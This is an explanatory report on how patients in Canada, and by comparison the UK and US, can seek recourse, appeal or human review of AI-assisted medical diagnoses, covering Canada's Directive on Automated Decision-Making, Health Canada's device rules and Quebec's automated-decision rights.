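# Recourse, appeal and human review for medical AI in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States

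## Recourse, appeal and human review: what the terms mean in medicine

Hospitals and clinics in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read scans and suggest diagnoses. AI software that its maker intends for a medical purpose is an AI medical device, and medical-device law applies to it. Both the software and the doctors who work with it are sometimes wrong. *Recourse* is any way for an affected person to get someone to look at a decision again, correct it or pay compensation for it. An *appeal* is a formal kind of recourse in which a body with the power to change the decision must reconsider it. The recourse available to a patient depends on who made the decision and which laws govern that decision-maker.

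### A missed cancer

Suppose a woman goes for a routine mammogram. An AI system gives her images a low risk score, a radiologist looks at them and agrees, and she gets a letter with a clear result. A year later she learns she has breast cancer.

Such cases occur but are uncommon. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, where one radiologist reads each examination and treats the AI's score as advice. They counted 205 cancers, 18 of which were found only after a clear result, a median of 239 days later. The AI had scored 8 of those 18 examinations as low risk, and in another 7 it had marked the wrong part of the breast. The study's counts also imply that radiologists caught 9 cancers in examinations with a low score, so their own reading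 added to what the AI detected.

A cancer that appears after a clear mammogram is not always somebody's mistake. Radiologists call it an interval cancer, and some interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier images. When Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists go back over 119 Swiss cases, the reviewers found visible signs in only 37. A smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, covered 46 cases, 19 of them with a low AI score. The radiologists judged that 12 of those 19 had been true negatives. So a woman who asks for a second look may well learn that nobody could have seen the tumour. That is still an answer, and she may want it as much as she wants anything else on this list:

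| What she might want | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Notice that AI helped to read her images | The hospital or the radiologist |
| An explanation of the result | The clinician, for her own case; the maker, for how the software works and how often it errs |
| A fresh human reading | The hospital or an outside clinician, perhaps with a payer's agreement to cover the cost |
| A corrected medical record | The hospital or clinic that holds it |
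| Compensation | A court, or the hospital, clinician or maker in a settlement |
| A repaired or withdrawn product | The maker, voluntarily or under orders from the device regulator |

None of the bodies in the right-hand column can provide every form of recourse. A device regulator may be able to make a company change software that thousands of clinics use, but it does not reopen an individual patient's diagnosis. A court can award that patient money years later and leave the software unchanged.

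### Review before the decision, recourse after it

*Human review* is a person's check of one particular output or decision, such as the radiologist's check of the images before the letter went out. *Human oversight* is the broader supervision of an AI system by a person while it is in use, including the power to override it. Human review can also happen after the decision, for example when a second radiologist re-examines last year's images because the patient has complained. It is then part of recourse.

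Human review before a decision protects patients even if they don't know about it or ask for it. It can fail because people tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. There is no such review in *autonomous diagnosis*, where software issues a result without a clinician interpreting the underlying image or data. Recourse, by contrast, usually starts with the patient, who can seek it only if she knows there is something to question.

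A missed cancer is an awkward case for appeal because the patient may not know that anything went wrong. An applicant who is refused a government benefit knows she has lost something, but a woman with a missed cancer gets a letter with good news. In the Johns Hopkins data, 8 of the 18 late-found cancers surfaced as a lump that someone could feel, and until then those patients had no obvious reason to doubt the letter. Even after the diagnosis, a patient will not think to ask about the software unless someone has told her about it. She also needs to know roughly how the hospital reached its result to have any basis for challenging it.

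In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2020) call a bare right to contest "empty". Their subject is *contestability*, the degree to which an affected person can in practice challenge an AI output or the decision based on it. They argue that a patient should be able to contest four things: the use of her data, possible bias, the system's performance, and how the hospital divides work between software and staff. From these they derive thirteen pieces of information that she would need, including the sources of her data, the system's measured accuracy, the alternatives to the diagnosis, and the name of whoever is legally responsible for it.

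All of this would be a lot for a frightened patient to take in, and Ploug and Holm do not propose giving it to everyone. They expect most people to be content with their doctor's explanation. The only duty they would apply every time AI gives advice is to tell the patient that it did so and that the clinician used it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body to which all three countries belong, combines the same steps in its principles for AI. As JD Supra's *AI Watch* paraphrases them, developers and users of AI should make people aware that they are dealing with it, and should enable those affected to understand the outcome and challenge it.

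It is not fully settled who or what can give a second opinion. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, allow that another, independent AI system might satisfy a right to one. That would not satisfy a patient who wants a person to look at her images, so a rule that promises "review" needs to specify who does it.

### Four kinds of rule

*Administrative law* governs decisions by public authorities. An *administrative decision* is one that an authority makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. Canada's rules on automated decisions fall under administrative law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal institutions use to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, and it includes a clause on recourse.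 The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions at about 97. Within those institutions, the Directive covers even software that only gives an officer a score or a summary before the officer decides.

The Directive does not cover a radiologist reading a mammogram in a provincial hospital. The federal guide's examples of administrative decisions include one from medicine, the approval of a drug for sale. By the same logic, the Directive could well apply if Health Canada used AI to help decide whether to license a mammography program. But the client in that decision would be the manufacturer, not the woman whose cancer was missed.

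*Product law* governs what manufacturers may sell. A manufacturer generally has to satisfy the regulator that its device is safe and works for a stated purpose, then keep collecting information about safety and performance once the device is on sale (*post-market surveillance*). These duties are mainly between the manufacturer and the regulator. Product law includes the rules of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical decision support software* gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, and not all of it counts as a medical device.

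The Canadian Directive therefore covers how a government treats the people it makes decisions about, while the MHRA and FDA rules cover whether a product is fit to sell. The Directive's recourse clause has no equivalent in the FDA's rules, but that is poor evidence that Canadian patients are better protected. The Canadian counterpart to the MHRA and the FDA is Health Canada, which regulates devices.

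*Data-protection law* governs what organisations do with personal information and gives the people it describes rights that can help when a record is wrong. Some of those rights apply to a *solely automated decision*, which in UK law is a decision with no meaningful human involvement. In the mammogram case a radiologist did look at the image, so whether these rights apply depends largely on how much involvement counts as meaningful.

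*Payer law* governs insurers and public programmes when they make a *coverage decision*, a decision about whether to pay for care. Nine of the 18 late-found cancers at Johns Hopkins were detected on extra MRI scans of women under high-risk surveillance. If an insurer had refused to pay for one of those scans, the patient would have had a decision to appeal. The misreading of her mammogram was not a coverage decision, so she cannot appeal it under payer law, though it may have done her more harm.

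Ordinary negligence law applies alongside all four. It is the usual basis for a compensation claim, whether or not a computer contributed to the error.

### How binding each text is

Statutes, and the regulations that ministers or agencies make under them, are *binding law*. Everyone within their scope has to obey them, and courts enforce them.

*Binding government policy*, such as the Canadian Directive, is an instruction that a government gives to its own departments. Officials must follow the Directive, and if they do not, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of federal administration, can impose any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. These sanctions apply within the government, and no clause in the Directive awards anything to a person harmed by a breach.

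*Non-binding guidance* sets out how an agency interprets the law or what it regards as good practice. A company does not break the law merely by departing from guidance, but it may find it harder to persuade the regulator that its product meets the legal standard. Much of what regulators have published about AI devices is non-binding, so a statement that a company "should" do something does not by itself create an enforceable right.

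### What the three device regulators agreed

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA have written guidance on AI devices together. The earliest joint text, in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), has ten principles. Most concern engineering. Makers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training data apart from test data, and monitor the software after release.

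Principle 7 comes closest to human review. Where a model has a "human in the loop", the regulators want attention to whether people can interpret its outputs, and they emphasise how the human and the AI perform as a team rather than how the model performs alone. For example, a maker of mammography software should test how well radiologists do when they use it, as well as whether the software itself finds most tumours. The principle concerns the design and testing of a product, so it does not require a radiologist to check a given image or give a patient the right to ask for a check.

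Under principle 9, users should have clear information about the device and "a means to communicate product concerns to the developer". This is the closest thing to a complaints route in the ten principles, but it is for concerns about the product, and those go to the company. It is also for users, and the user of mammography software is normally the radiologist, although the regulators mention patients as one possible audience.

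In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which all three countries belong, issued its own ten principles. The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now presents these as building on the 2021 set. The two lists are similar overall, and *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) called them "practically identical", but principle 7 changed. In IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), it no longer applies only where there is a human in the loop. It now covers potential overreliance, the device's level of autonomy and foreseeable misuse, and includes patients and caregivers where they interact with the device. The text also refers once to the "rights, safety, and welfare of patients", in a passage about software engineering and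 the ethical use of data. IMDRF has since drafted a longer document on the same foundation, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026).

The three regulators' transparency principles, from June 2024, address patients more directly. The MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) lists the relevant audiences, who include people who receive care with a device, clinicians, administrators and payers. It defines "logic" as information about how the device reached a result, and "explainability" as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand. The regulators see value in providing the logic when it is available and easily understood, and note that transparency helps people detect and investigate errors. Health Canada's document of the same title has the same content. All of this is guidance,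 which the regulators offer as "considerations".

None of the 2021 principles, the 2024 principles or the 2025 successor mentions appeal, redress, complaints or compensation, or requires hospitals to tell patients that they used such a device. The regulators covered only some of the information a patient would need for recourse. That is understandable for agencies whose job is to regulate products, but it means a patient has to look to other law for a remedy.

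### What rules, experiments, records and surveys can show

The text of a rule shows who owes what to whom and who can enforce it, but not whether anyone complies. Experiments are better at isolating the effect of the software. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is good evidence that this way of using AI did not make screening substantially worse. The result does not show what happened when one of those women asked for an explanation. Records of systems in use, such as the Johns Hopkins data, reflect ordinary working conditions but usually lack a comparison group. Files of complaints and appeals include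 only people who knew they could complain and did so. Surveys can reach the people missing from those files, but they measure what respondents think they would want, and most respondents have never had to challenge a diagnosis.

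## Canada: the Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019. It applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions, or to help officials make them, if the department built, bought or significantly changed the software after 1 April 2020. Departments must estimate how much harm a system could do and take stricter precautions when the estimate is higher. A one-sentence clause also requires them to deal with recourse, but its effect depends almost entirely on other law.

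The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the Directive four times. According to its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the first two reviews tightened the rules on transparency and quality and led to guidance for departments. The third produced changes that took effect on 25 April 2023. According to the Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), these changes extended the rules to internal matters such as hiring and security screening, and required departments to publish their risk assessments and expert reviews before launching a system. The fourth review led to a consultation draft in November 2024 and to a revised Directive in June 2025, as Macdonald noted in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (2025). The revision kept the basic design, in which a questionnaire assigns each system to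 one of four impact levels.

### From questionnaire to impact level

The official responsible for the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it:

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
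|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up its risk points. If it has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. A score of up to 25% is level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and above 75% is level IV (very high).

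Suppose a department plans to use software that reads doctors' reports and recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. The software scores 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the software drops to level II. This matters to applicants because a person must make the final decision at level III but not at level II. The reduction can move any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59% from level III to level II.

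The level is also a rough guide to how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. The questions on the decision and its impact together carry 60 points, or 36% of the total, so a system could score the maximum on both and still be at level II. It would need another 27 points, from its data or algorithm for instance, to reach level III. A system that handles medical files would probably get many of those points because the data questions cover personal information and security classification. Those points would reflect how sensitive the files are rather than how serious an error would be.

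The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that doesn't know how long the effects of a wrong refusal last can therefore score lower than one that knows they are permanent, which seems backwards for a risk assessment.

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version on the government's Open Government Portal. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. For systems at level II or above, outside experts also check the answers.

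### What each level requires

The April 2023 text set these requirements:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As level III |
| Explanation | General explanation on a website | Individual explanation after a refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
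| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Human involvement | Not required for each decision | Not required for each decision | Set points for human intervention, and a human final decision | As level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

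A department that has to give notice must do so through every channel it uses, including online, by post, by telephone and in person. The 2023 text exempted level I systems from notice. The consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have ended that exemption. It would also have required staff training at every level and an assistant deputy minister's approval for levels I and II.

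A department owes a person an individual explanation only when a decision denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. This is sensible for benefits, because few people ask why they were approved, but it leaves gaps. The Directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity, yet an applicant whose file is put in a slower queue has not been refused anything and so is not owed an individual explanation. The same would be true of someone who received a wrong but reassuring answer, like the woman with the missed cancer.

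At levels III and IV, *human involvement* means human review before the decision, whether or not the client asks for it. The requirement does not let clients at levels I and II insist on human review. The 2023 text did not specify how thorough the review must be, so an official who reads a machine's recommendation for thirty seconds and signs it has arguably made the final decision. The 2024 draft was more demanding. At levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. At levels I and II, staff would take part in quality assurance and could override decisions, though the system could still decide without them.

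*Peer review* checks the system before launch, so it does not involve any individual's case. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for it. The reviewer, who should normally have at least five years of relevant experience, confirms the impact level, looks at the data and the evidence of bias testing, and checks that the department has taken steps to meet the recourse requirement. If the questionnaire contains discrepancies, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with them. The process is weak on independence because the department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the work, and can reject the recommendations. However, the guide asks both sides to disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and it recommends choosing someone from outside the department.

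### The recourse clause

Section 6.4 of the 2023 text requires only that the department provide "any applicable recourse options that are available" to people who want to contest a decision.

The words "applicable" and "available" limit the recourse clause to routes that already exist. A department must tell refused applicants about a tribunal if Parliament has given them one, but the clause does not require anyone to set one up. A department could probably comply by adding a paragraph to the end of its refusal letter.

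The drafting history suggests that the duty to "provide" recourse is a duty to inform people about it. In the 2024 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat replaced "providing" with "informing" and described this as an editorial change for clarity. If the change was only editorial, the Secretariat already understood the clause as a duty to give people information. The clause could also be read more generously, as a duty to supply recourse, and the Government of Canada guide on the Directive's scope does summarise it as a duty to "provide recourse on decisions". On that reading, a department that offered no way to challenge a decision would be in breach.

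The clause also covers only challenges to "the administrative decision". It gives a client no separate right to contest the score, summary or recommendation that the software gave the official. She can raise a faulty score when she challenges the decision, but if the official reached a favourable decision despite the score, the clause does not help her get it corrected. The clause also doesn't guarantee that a human will reconsider the decision, which depends on the rules of the route she takes.

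Recourse is a baseline requirement, so it is the same at every impact level. A person who loses a minor permit and a person who loses a disability pension both get whatever recourse the law already provides. The pensioner will often have better routes to recourse, but Parliament created those routes, not the Directive.

A duty to inform still has some value. The 2023 text also requires explanations to include relevant recourse options "where appropriate", so a refused applicant should learn the reasons and how to challenge the refusal at the same time. Because the time limits are short, this can determine whether she challenges it at all.

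### The routes that already exist

*Internal reconsideration* is usually the first step. The applicant asks the department to look at the decision again and can send new evidence. It costs little and doesn't require a lawyer. Under the Canada Pension Plan (CPP), for example, a person refused a disability benefit has 90 days to ask for reconsideration.

The next step, where a statute provides one, is an appeal to a tribunal. For CPP disability benefits, this is the Social Security Tribunal, which is independent of the department that refused the claim. Its General Division can take new medical evidence and substitute its own decision. A claimant who loses there can ask the Appeal Division for permission to appeal. If it grants permission, it hears the case afresh.

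The last resort is *judicial review*, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Under the Federal Courts Act, a person directly affected by a federal decision can apply to the Federal Court, or to the Federal Court of Appeal if the decision came from certain tribunals. The normal time limit is 30 days, though a judge can extend it. Courts usually expect the applicant to have first used any adequate reconsideration or appeal process.

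The Supreme Court of Canada set the usual standard of review in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Reviewing courts start by presuming that they should ask whether the decision was *reasonable*. They look at whether the reasoning holds together and whether the facts and the law can justify the outcome, not whether they would have decided the same way. For a few kinds of question, including constitutional ones, they apply a stricter standard called correctness and reach their own answer. They also judge for themselves whether the procedure was fair.

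This standard gives a claimant some grounds to challenge AI-assisted decisions. She can argue that a decision was unreasonable if the official relied on a risk score that the reasons don't explain, or if the reasons don't address a specialist's report that the software failed to extract. But a judge will not normally hear new medical evidence or decide whether she is too ill to work. If she wins, the court usually sends the case back for a new decision, which may still go against her but with better reasons.

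She could also try to rely on the Directive itself. It does not give her a right to sue for a breach, but Canadian courts recognise a doctrine of *legitimate expectations*, under which a public body that has made a clear promise about its procedure may have to keep it. She could make that argument if a department published a commitment to human review and then skipped the review. The doctrine protects only procedure, so at best it would get her a properly conducted decision, not a guarantee of the benefit.

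### The 2024 proposals and the 2025 revision

The November 2024 draft added a second sentence to the recourse section, which would require departments to ensure that recourse options are "timely, effective, and easy to access". This went well beyond telling people where to complain and was the draft's most important proposal for anyone who wants to challenge a decision.

It would have been hard to apply, though. The duty fell on the official who runs the programme, and that official can add staff to speed up reconsiderations but has no control over the calendar of an independent tribunal or a court. The draft also set no time limit and did not define "effective". The duty might still have been useful to a peer reviewer, who could have asked how long people wait and how many give up.

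Under another proposal, departments would have documented client complaints, unexpected impacts and occasions when staff overrode the software, then used these records to find and correct problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presented this mainly as a protection for people with disabilities, but it would be good for everyone else too, because a single refusal can look like bad luck until someone notices many similar ones. The draft did not list successful appeals among these records, even though they are some of the best evidence that a system is getting cases wrong.

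The Secretariat's guidance since the revision confirms some of the other changes. Departments now have to approve their AIA as well as review and update it, and they have a second reporting requirement in addition to the older duty to publish information on how well a system works. On recourse, however, the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page on the AIA refers to "providing applicable recourse options", which is close to the 2023 wording. It does not mention a standard of timely and effective recourse or a log of complaints and overrides. Both are best treated as proposals from 2024 rather than binding rules.

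### Enforcement and public information

Section 7 of the 2023 text set out the Treasury Board's power to impose sanctions for a breach. The 2024 draft deleted that section, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said duplicated the government's broader Policy on Service and Digital. The draft also tried to strengthen supervision by having the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective, transparent and compliant, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual overview.

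None of this gives a client anyone to complain to about a breach of the Directive, but she can read the department's published AIA. Its section on procedural fairness covers audit trails, any reasons that the system produces and the recourse process, so it is a good place to find out what recourse the department believes it offers for a particular system. A department can miss 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still get the 15% discount, so it can give a weak answer about recourse and still score well if its other answers are strong.

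An AIA is useful only to someone who knows that the system exists. In the first phase of stakeholder engagement for the third review, which drew 20 submissions, stakeholders called for a public register of automated decision systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*). The government launched a register of AI uses on 28 November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). It lists more than 400 uses, including early research projects and tools in service (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa launches public registry listing more than 400 federal AI projects*, 2025). The law professor Teresa Scassa described it as a "minimum viable product" in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, and the government invited comments on this first version until 31 March 2026. A register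 can show that a department uses a certain tool, but an applicant can't learn from it whether the tool was used on her file.

### Three medical decisions

The Government of Canada guide sets five conditions for the Directive to apply. A federal department must be using the system and must have developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020. The system must contribute to an administrative decision, replace or assist human judgment, and be in use on real clients. A pilot counts if its results affect some of those clients. Software that only does arithmetic or applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age, does not count.

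**A disability benefit.** Suppose Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for CPP disability benefits, used software to summarise applicants' medical files. The guide lists summaries that officers use to determine eligibility, so the Directive would apply even if an officer made every decision. Suppose the software then left a neurologist's letter out of one summary and the officer refused the claim. If the system was at level II or above, the applicant should get an individual explanation. If the explanation shows that nobody considered the letter, she can send it again and ask for reconsideration, then go to the tribunal if necessary. The Directive would work well in this case because the explanation would help her use a route that can change the result.

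The outcome is different if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose a hospital's software missed a lesion on her brain scan, a radiologist agreed, and the neurologist wrote to the department that the scan was normal. The department's software may have summarised that letter perfectly. She would need a new medical opinion to win. The tribunal could accept it and award the benefit, but it would be deciding only whether she is entitled to a pension, so its decision would not change the hospital's report or compensate her for late treatment.

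The Directive's reach also depends on which federal body makes the decision. The disability tax credit requires a medical practitioner to certify the applicant's impairment, much as a disability pension relies on medical evidence. The Canada Revenue Agency decides who gets the credit, and the Directive does not apply to the agency because of its founding statute. An applicant can still dispute a refusal under tax law, but without the protection of the Directive's rules on notice, explanation and human decisions.

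**Health Canada's authorisation of a product.** The Directive covers drug approvals and probably licences for diagnostic software, which Health Canada issues under separate rules on medical devices. If Health Canada used AI to summarise the evidence in an application, or to recommend an outcome to the official who decides, the company applying would be the client and would get the notice, the explanation of a refusal and the information about recourse. It could apply for judicial review or ask the department to reconsider.

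A patient harmed by the product is in a much weaker position. A mistaken approval favours the company, so it triggers no individual explanation. To challenge the approval in court, the patient would first have to persuade a judge that it directly affected her or that she should be allowed to sue in the public interest. If she won, the department might have to reconsider the licence, but the ruling would not change her diagnosis.

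A provincial hospital that uses AI to read a scan fails the first condition because it is not a federal department. It also fails the third because a radiologist's reading there is not an administrative decision. The Directive defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official of a covered institution makes under an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative (the executive's remaining common-law powers). So the Directive does not require the hospital to tell the patient about the software, have a human check the result or explain how to challenge it, even if an error is serious. The patient has to look to provincial law and the hospital's own procedures.

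### Care that federal departments provide

Some patients get their care from the federal government. Indigenous Services Canada provides or funds nursing and primary care in remote First Nations communities, and the Correctional Service of Canada is responsible for health care in federal prisons. If a federal nurse used AI to read a chest X-ray, the patient would be a client of a federal department and the software would be assisting the nurse's judgment. It is unclear whether a diagnosis is an administrative decision.

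An ordinary diagnosis is probably not an administrative decision. A nurse who concludes that a patient has pneumonia is applying professional skill and doesn't need any power from Parliament to do so. All the guide's examples of administrative decisions involve official powers over permits, benefits, entry to Canada, appointments, product approvals or investigations.

There is a serious argument that the Directive does cover clinical decisions. The guide's short definition covers any decision with "the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests", and a patient has an interest in a correct diagnosis. The argument is stronger in prisons, because the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the Correctional Service to provide every inmate with essential health care. A decision that a prisoner does not need to see a specialist can therefore determine whether he gets care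 that the law entitles him to. If software scored his X-ray as normal and an official refused the referral on that basis, the score could well be a "related assessment about a client", which the Directive also covers.

It is easier to judge whether the Directive applies to coverage decisions. If Indigenous Services Canada used AI to help decide whether to pay for a patient's travel to a distant hospital, the decision would closely resemble the benefit decisions on the guide's list. The patient could then have protection under the Directive if the department refused to pay, but no similar protection if the nurse's software had missed the illness.

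The Canadian Armed Forces fall outside the Directive because they are not a "department" under the Financial Administration Act, but the Department of National Defence is one. Whether the Directive could apply to software in a military clinic might therefore depend on which of the two organisations was using it, and patients could not be expected to know that.

The guide tells departments to consult their lawyers when they are unsure whether a decision is administrative, and invites them to comply voluntarily when a system falls outside the Directive. A federal clinic could do so by telling patients about the software and naming someone who will arrange a second reading, but the Directive requires this only if the clinic's diagnoses count as administrative decisions.

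## Canada: the rules that reach hospitals and clinics

Most Canadians get their diagnoses in provincial hospitals and private clinics, where the Directive does not apply. Federal device law determines whether a company may sell diagnostic software, and provincial law governs how hospitals and clinics treat patients and handle patient information. Neither gives patients a general right to have a person re-examine an AI-assisted diagnosis. Quebec gives people a right to respond to automated decisions, but it does not apply if a clinician helped make the decision.

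### Licensing the software

Health Canada sorts medical devices into four classes by risk, and a manufacturer needs a licence for anything above Class I. Diagnostic software is usually in Class II, or in Class III if a wrong reading could put a patient in immediate danger. Under Health Canada's *Draft guidance document* (2023) on machine learning, applications for Class III and IV devices should include clinical evidence, while makers of Class II devices need only have it available on request. Health Canada could therefore check software less closely when its errors harm patients slowly than when it reads emergency scans.

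Some software needs no licence because Health Canada doesn't treat it as a device. According to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *A Gap in the Canadian Regulatory Framework for Health-Adjacent Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, such software must not analyse medical images or signals, must display, analyse or print medical information, and must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. A program that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A program that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms and blood results, and leaves the decision to the doctor, may meet all three. If it does, the device rules on labelling and incident reports don't apply to it either.

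### What Health Canada expects from makers of AI devices

Health Canada published its final guidance on machine learning in February 2025, and its list, *Guidance documents on medical devices*, now dates the guidance 1 April 2026. Under the guidance, a maker can use a "predetermined change control plan" to get approval in advance for specified changes to its software. The plan was in the 2023 draft and, as BLG's *Health Canada's evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) shows, in the 2025 text, although NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026) describes the new version as introducing it. The guidance isn't law, and NSF notes that a maker may take another approach if it can justify it scientifically.

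Under the draft, a maker should tell Health Canada who will use the device, how its output fits into the clinic's work, and how far it can perform a clinical function with little or no intervention by a clinician. The draft does not require a clinician to have a role, and it has no general ban on autonomous diagnosis, but Health Canada could refuse a licence if it thought the software unsafe without a human check.

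The maker should also consider automation bias in its risk analysis. Under the final text, according to BLG, makers should also consider confabulated and misleading outputs. This suggests that Health Canada had generative AI in mind by 2025.

The draft's suggestions for labelling would be useful to a patient challenging a result. They include a statement that the device uses machine learning, instructions for interpreting each output, test results for different groups of patients, and known ways the device fails. A woman whose cancer was missed might learn from such a label that the software performs worse on dense breasts. However, the label goes to the radiologist. BLG reports that the final guidance includes patients among those who need clear information about a device, but the guidance can't oblige a hospital to give them the label.

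Makers should also explain how they will monitor performance after the device goes on sale, and Health Canada recently gained more power over this stage. The regulations used to limit licence conditions to tests of the device and reports of the results. Since 1 January 2026, the Minister of Health has been able to impose a wider range of conditions at any point in a device's life, according to *Health Canada Regulatory and Policy Updates* (Randall, 2026), presented to an international meeting of regulators. NSF gives long-term follow-up and data on under-represented patients as typical examples. These conditions are binding, unlike the guidance. Health Canada could, for instance, require a mammography company to count the cancers that appear after a low score, which would mostly help future patients.

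The 2023 draft gives patients no way to appeal, complain or seek compensation, and BLG's account of the final version does not mention one. The draft mentions complaint handling only as something a manufacturer might include in its plan for monitoring changes to the software. Randall reported that manufacturers, by contrast, have a single level of appeal when they ask Health Canada to reconsider a decision on a licence application, under guidance in effect since 2 February 2026.

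### Reporting a device that failed

Under section 60 of the Government of Canada's *Medical Devices Regulations (SOR/98-282)*, a manufacturer or importer must send a preliminary report within 10 days of learning of an incident in Canada if someone died or their health seriously deteriorated, or within 30 days if neither happened but could if the incident recurred. Hospitals are also legally required to report in writing within 30 days of documenting an incident, according to Health Canada's *Report a medical device incident*. The hospital requirement does not cover independent imaging clinics, but the company that supplied a clinic's software must still report incidents it learns of.

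A missed cancer may not count as an incident. The regulations cover harm related to a failure of the device, a decline in its effectiveness, or inadequate labels or instructions. Suppose a company says that its software finds 90% of cancers. The software will miss one in ten even when it works as described, so a hospital could reasonably decide that a single miss was not a failure. Ten misses in a month after the hospital installed a new scanner would be much harder to dismiss. The hospital also has to suspect the software, and if a radiologist agreed with its low score, the staff may record the error as hers.

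Patients can report problems too. Health Canada's *Mandatory reporting of serious adverse drug reactions and medical device incidents* says that reports from companies, health professionals and the public are often the first sign of a safety problem. A patient could also complain to the manufacturer. Health Canada's *Guidance on Investigation of Reported Medical Device Problems (GUI-0065)* explains that manufacturers, importers and distributors have to investigate reported problems. The regulations require these companies to keep records of consumer complaints, but don't require them to share their findings with the person who complained.

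### Quebec's right to respond to an automated decision

Since 22 September 2023, two Quebec privacy statutes, one for public bodies and one for private businesses, have given people rights when an organisation uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing". A third statute, the Act respecting health and social services information, has governed hospitals and many private clinics since 1 July 2024 and has a similar rule for health information.

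The organisation must tell the person that the decision was automated, at the latest when it tells her the result. If she asks, it must also tell her what personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and that she has a right to have the information corrected. The organisation must also give her a chance to present her observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

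Quebec's law works well for a fully automated diagnosis. Suppose a clinic photographs a diabetic man's retinas, and software reports that he has no eye disease and doesn't need to see a specialist. No clinician looks at the photographs. The clinic would have to tell him that the result was automated. If his vision had been getting blurry, he could say so to someone with the authority to send him to a specialist anyway. He would not have a full right of appeal, because the law guarantees him a hearing by someone able to review the decision but sets no standard or deadline for the review.

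The hospital would owe the woman with the missed mammogram none of these things under the Quebec rule. A radiologist also read her images, so the decision was not based "exclusively" on automated processing, however heavily the radiologist relied on the score. She could reasonably argue that a radiologist who approves hundreds of low scores without really looking has not taken part in the decision, but she would need evidence of how the radiologist worked that day, which she is unlikely to have.

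The rule may have more effect before the diagnosis, when some hospitals use software to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. If the software alone moves a patient to the back of the queue, that ranking could be a fully automated decision even though a doctor later signs the diagnosis. People could dispute whether a place in a queue counts as a "decision" under the rule, but the delay may matter a great deal to a patient with a brain bleed.

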